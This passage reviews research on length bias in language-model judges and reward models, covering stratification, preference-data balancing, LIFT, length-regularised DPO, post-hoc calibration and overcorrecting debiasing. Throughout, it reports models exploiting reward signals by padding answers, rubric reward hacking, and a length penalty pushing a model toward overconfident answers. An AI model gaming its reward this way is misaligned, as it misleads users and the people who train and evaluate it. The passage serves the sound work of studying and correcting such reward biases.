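Because the limit is fixed, a narrow win earns half a point if the answer is 500 characters longer than the baseline's, but nothing if it is 501 characters longer. A developer can therefore pad answers up to the limit without penalty. Using three baseline models makes this harder, because their answers differ in length and the limit therefore falls at a different length for each. The truncation attack should also work poorly here, because an answer cut to a few characters would usually be much worse than the baseline's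 and lose a full point.

A limit in characters is also stricter on long answers, relative to their length, than on short ones. An answer of 600 characters can narrowly beat one of 200 and keep its half point despite being three times as long, while an answer of 6,600 characters that narrowly beats one of 6,000 gets nothing because it is 10% longer. A limit based on the ratio of the lengths would treat these cases more sensibly, and reducing the reward gradually as the ratio grows would remove the abrupt cutoff.

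## Which approaches help when the judge's verdicts train a model?

Wrong verdicts can cancel out in a leaderboard, but training uses every verdict. Training also reinforces whatever earns reward, so a slight preference for length that would barely change a leaderboard can make every answer longer.

AlpacaEval's regression and stratification correct only an average, rather than single verdicts. The regression also needs to know which model wrote an answer and to which question. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that this information is not generally available when a reward model scores answers. Changing the judge's prompt, cutting or rewriting answers, limiting their length and applying WildBench's rule for narrow wins all affect single verdicts. Researchers who train models have mostly changed the preference data or subtracted a length penalty from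 the reward. Most of their experiments use reward models, which learn from earlier verdicts by people or language models.

### How much of the gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used stratification to find out what reinforcement learning had improved. They trained Llama 7B models on three sets of preferences: human verdicts on answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues in which different prompts produced the better and worse replies (RLCD).

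They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each group. The gain that length does not explain is

Σ (n_b / N) · (average reward after − average reward before),

where n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. If training had only made answers longer, this sum would be zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
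|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length groups | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

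On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, which makes those shares uncertain. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. This gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less to gain from added length.

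The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three datasets. Training on it gave almost the same win rates as training on the learned reward.

The language models that judged these comparisons may also have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, yet won less often than answers from the model trained with the length-only reward, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without that penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack. Rewarding length can therefore produce some detail that readers want.

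### Balancing the preference data

To stop the reward model from learning to prefer longer answers, Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs from its training data until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

This worked well on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. Its answers beat the ordinarily trained model's in 57% of comparisons, although the reward model's accuracy had dropped from 70% to 61.9%.

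On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy after balancing was 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and the paper gives no result for a model trained with that reward model. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the model trained after balancing won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

Reward models can remain biased toward longer answers even after the training data is balanced, because they learn little from most pairs. The longer answer won in most of the pairs they learned with confidence and lost in most of the pairs they confidently got wrong. Models can apparently learn to prefer length from a few easy examples, even when longer answers don't win more often across the whole dataset.

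Singhal and colleagues also tried "truncation", which drops training pairs rather than shortening answers. They kept only the pairs on which a first reward model was uncertain, about half of the total. The resulting models won 44%, 44% and 50% of comparisons with the ordinary models on the three datasets. Leaving overlong answers out of reinforcement learning cut the average answer on WebGPT to 127 tokens, with a win rate of 48%, but the reward did not rise on the other two datasets.

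Adding pairs worked better than removing them. Each added pair combined an answer that had lost on its own question with a winning answer to a different question, and labeled the relevant answer as better. This lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The trained models' win rates were 49%, 58% and 44%, so adding pairs did not help on every dataset either.

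### Reversing a pair with a length limit

Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), the training method in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, makes the wanted length part of the question. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 120. LIFT adds two new pairs to the training data:

1. With a limit of 210 words, both answers comply and the 200-word answer still wins.
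2. With a random limit between the two lengths, say 150 words, the 200-word answer breaks the limit, so the 120-word answer becomes the winner.

If the shorter answer was already preferred, it wins under both limits. The model then trains with DPO on the original and new pairs. A word count overrides the original verdict, so nobody has to estimate the judge's bias.

The table compares three ways of training Llama 2 70B. Length-regularised DPO adds a length term to the training objective. The first three columns of figures come from AlpacaEval-LI, which counts an overlong answer as a loss, and the last column comes from ordinary AlpacaEval.

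| Training | Over the limit (%) | Win rate (%) | Win rate within the limit (%) | Average words, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 65.8 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 211 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 45.0 | 7.7 | 14.0 | 187 |
| LIFT with DPO | 7.1 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 220 |

LIFT nearly triples the win rate, but almost all of the gain comes from keeping responses within the length limits. The win rate among responses within the limit, calculated as for the other models on AlpacaEval-LI, hardly changes. Even when the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the LIFT model exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the standard DPO model exceeded nearly all of them.

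Without a stated length limit, the LIFT model wrote slightly more than the standard one. LIFT therefore suits a developer whose users say how long an answer should be, but it doesn't correct excessive length when users give no limit.

### A length term in the training objective

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the length-regularised version. DPO gives each answer an implicit score,

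s = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Standard DPO treats s_w − s_l, the winner's score minus the loser's, as the log-odds of the recorded preference. Park and colleagues use

(s_w − s_l) + α(length of winner − length of loser).

This resembles the length term in AlpacaEval's regression. Length accounts for part of the verdict, so the model's own scores need to account for less of it, and the length term disappears once training ends. However, the researcher chooses α, while AlpacaEval estimates its coefficient from the verdicts.

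If α is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer, the length term contributes 0.5. The formula then predicts the right winner with 62% probability before training begins, so the pair changes the model less. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the prediction starts at 38%, and the pair initially has about 1.65 times as much influence as the one with the longer winner.

Park and colleagues tested this on dialogues and summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The preferred dialogue answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7), yet standard DPO produced answers about twice as long. Adding the length term kept lengths close to those of the starting model and did not significantly change win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. Among models with similar answer lengths, those trained with the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher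 on summaries.

The doubling came from answers outside the training data. On the original pairs, the implicit scores had little or no correlation with length, so checking only those pairs would not have revealed the bias. On answers the model wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the scores, and the bias appeared even with the length term.

### Subtracting the trend from each reward

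Post-hoc reward calibration comes closest to regression adjustment for single verdicts. Huang, Qiu and colleagues fit a smooth curve of a reward model's scores against answer length, using locally weighted regression, which gives nearby lengths the most influence. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score.

For example, suppose the curve is 2.0 for answers of 800 characters and 2.6 for answers of 1,600. Subtracting the curve leaves 0.2 for a short answer that scored 2.2 and −0.1 for a long one that scored 2.5, so the short answer now ranks higher. The curve can slope either way, so the method also works on reward models that score short answers higher.

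Like AlpacaEval's regression, calibration can remove credit that longer answers deserve, because it counts the whole trend as bias.

The usual alternative is a fixed penalty per character. Across 33 reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, while calibration reduced it to 0.02. The same penalty can't suit reward models that score on different scales. It can also introduce a bias against longer answers, since Soumik found that some judges do not favour them.

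Huang, Qiu and colleagues then used the calibrated scores for training. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they took five answers from a model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring for DPO. Using the calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B, and the fixed penalty also helped.

The length-controlled win rate is not a very independent test because it itself corrects for length. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following are a better test. Training on the original scores lowered the average on these benchmarks, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and both the penalty and the calibration reduced this drop.

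The method also works with a prompted judge. The researchers converted GPT-4's preference probabilities to log-odds and subtracted the part that the length difference predicted. The resulting model ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as the ranking from AlpacaEval's regression did.

### When debiasing overshoots

Several newer reward models penalise verbosity. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five on school maths problems. Each model chose between a wrong solution of about 184 words and a correct one, which was either the ordinary version (about 171 words) or a lengthened version (about 477 words). The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

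| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Lengthened correct answer | Lengthened, after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The older model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths and preferred the long answer. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this selection overcorrected for it.

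The finding may not extend beyond lengthened maths solutions. On RewardBench 2, a general collection of questions, the same four models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may contain useful detail, while the lengthened maths solutions mostly add explanation to an answer that was already correct.

For the debiasing in the last column, the researchers compared the reward model's internal activations for long and ordinary correct answers. They called the average difference a "length direction" and removed the component along it from the activations. This narrowed the gap for all five models and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

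Post-hoc calibration can also overcorrect when both length and reward vary by task type. Suppose coding answers are longer and earn higher rewards than factual answers, but length has no effect within either group. Rewards still rise with length overall, so subtracting that trend penalises the longer of two equally good coding answers.

Training usually compares answers to the same question, so the correlation between reward and length within each question matters. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval question. When they pooled all the questions, calibration reduced the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within questions, the correlation's average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer models then preferred shorter answers. Removing the length direction reduced the average strength within questions to about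 0.04.

### How current training systems control length

Recent systems often judge length relative to something specific to the question. *Read Before You Use* uses a reference answer. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a language-model judge gives an answer to a question about images between 0 and 1 for correctness, and the penalty is

−½ · min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G),

where L is the answer's word count and G the reference's. With a 20-word reference, an answer loses nothing up to 40 words, 0.25 at 60 words and 0.5 from 80 words. A model can still pad up to twice the reference length for free.

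*How2Everything* (2026) rewards answers for staying near the reference length. Without that reward, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 149 tokens instead of 97, and its score on written procedures was 67.0 instead of 48.6. The paper attributes the higher score to the model exploiting verbosity, but the score alone can't show how much of the extra text was useful.

Other systems compare each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, which avoids penalising long answers to questions that need them. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards within each question's group of answers kept the average at 1,178, while the score on Arena-Hard rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

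*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives a bonus for brevity only to answers that already score well, so the model cannot earn it with a short, bad answer. Most of the growth in the model's output length came from the reasoning it wrote before answering. The judge never saw that reasoning, so a preference for longer answers cannot directly explain this growth.

Rubric rewards also seem to need some length control. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and each added claim could introduce an error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers kept growing without the length penalty. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no rubric, they shrank almost to nothing.

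### Shorter answers with a new fault

A length penalty can shorten answers and still make the model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. But accuracy on open factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%, and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

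The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The penalty therefore pushed the model from a bias for long answers toward a bias for confident ones. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots. The same corrected reward model can affect the models trained with it differently, even though its test scores stay the same. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend using a corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, then checking the trained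 models' answers for accuracy, overconfidence and flattery as well as length.
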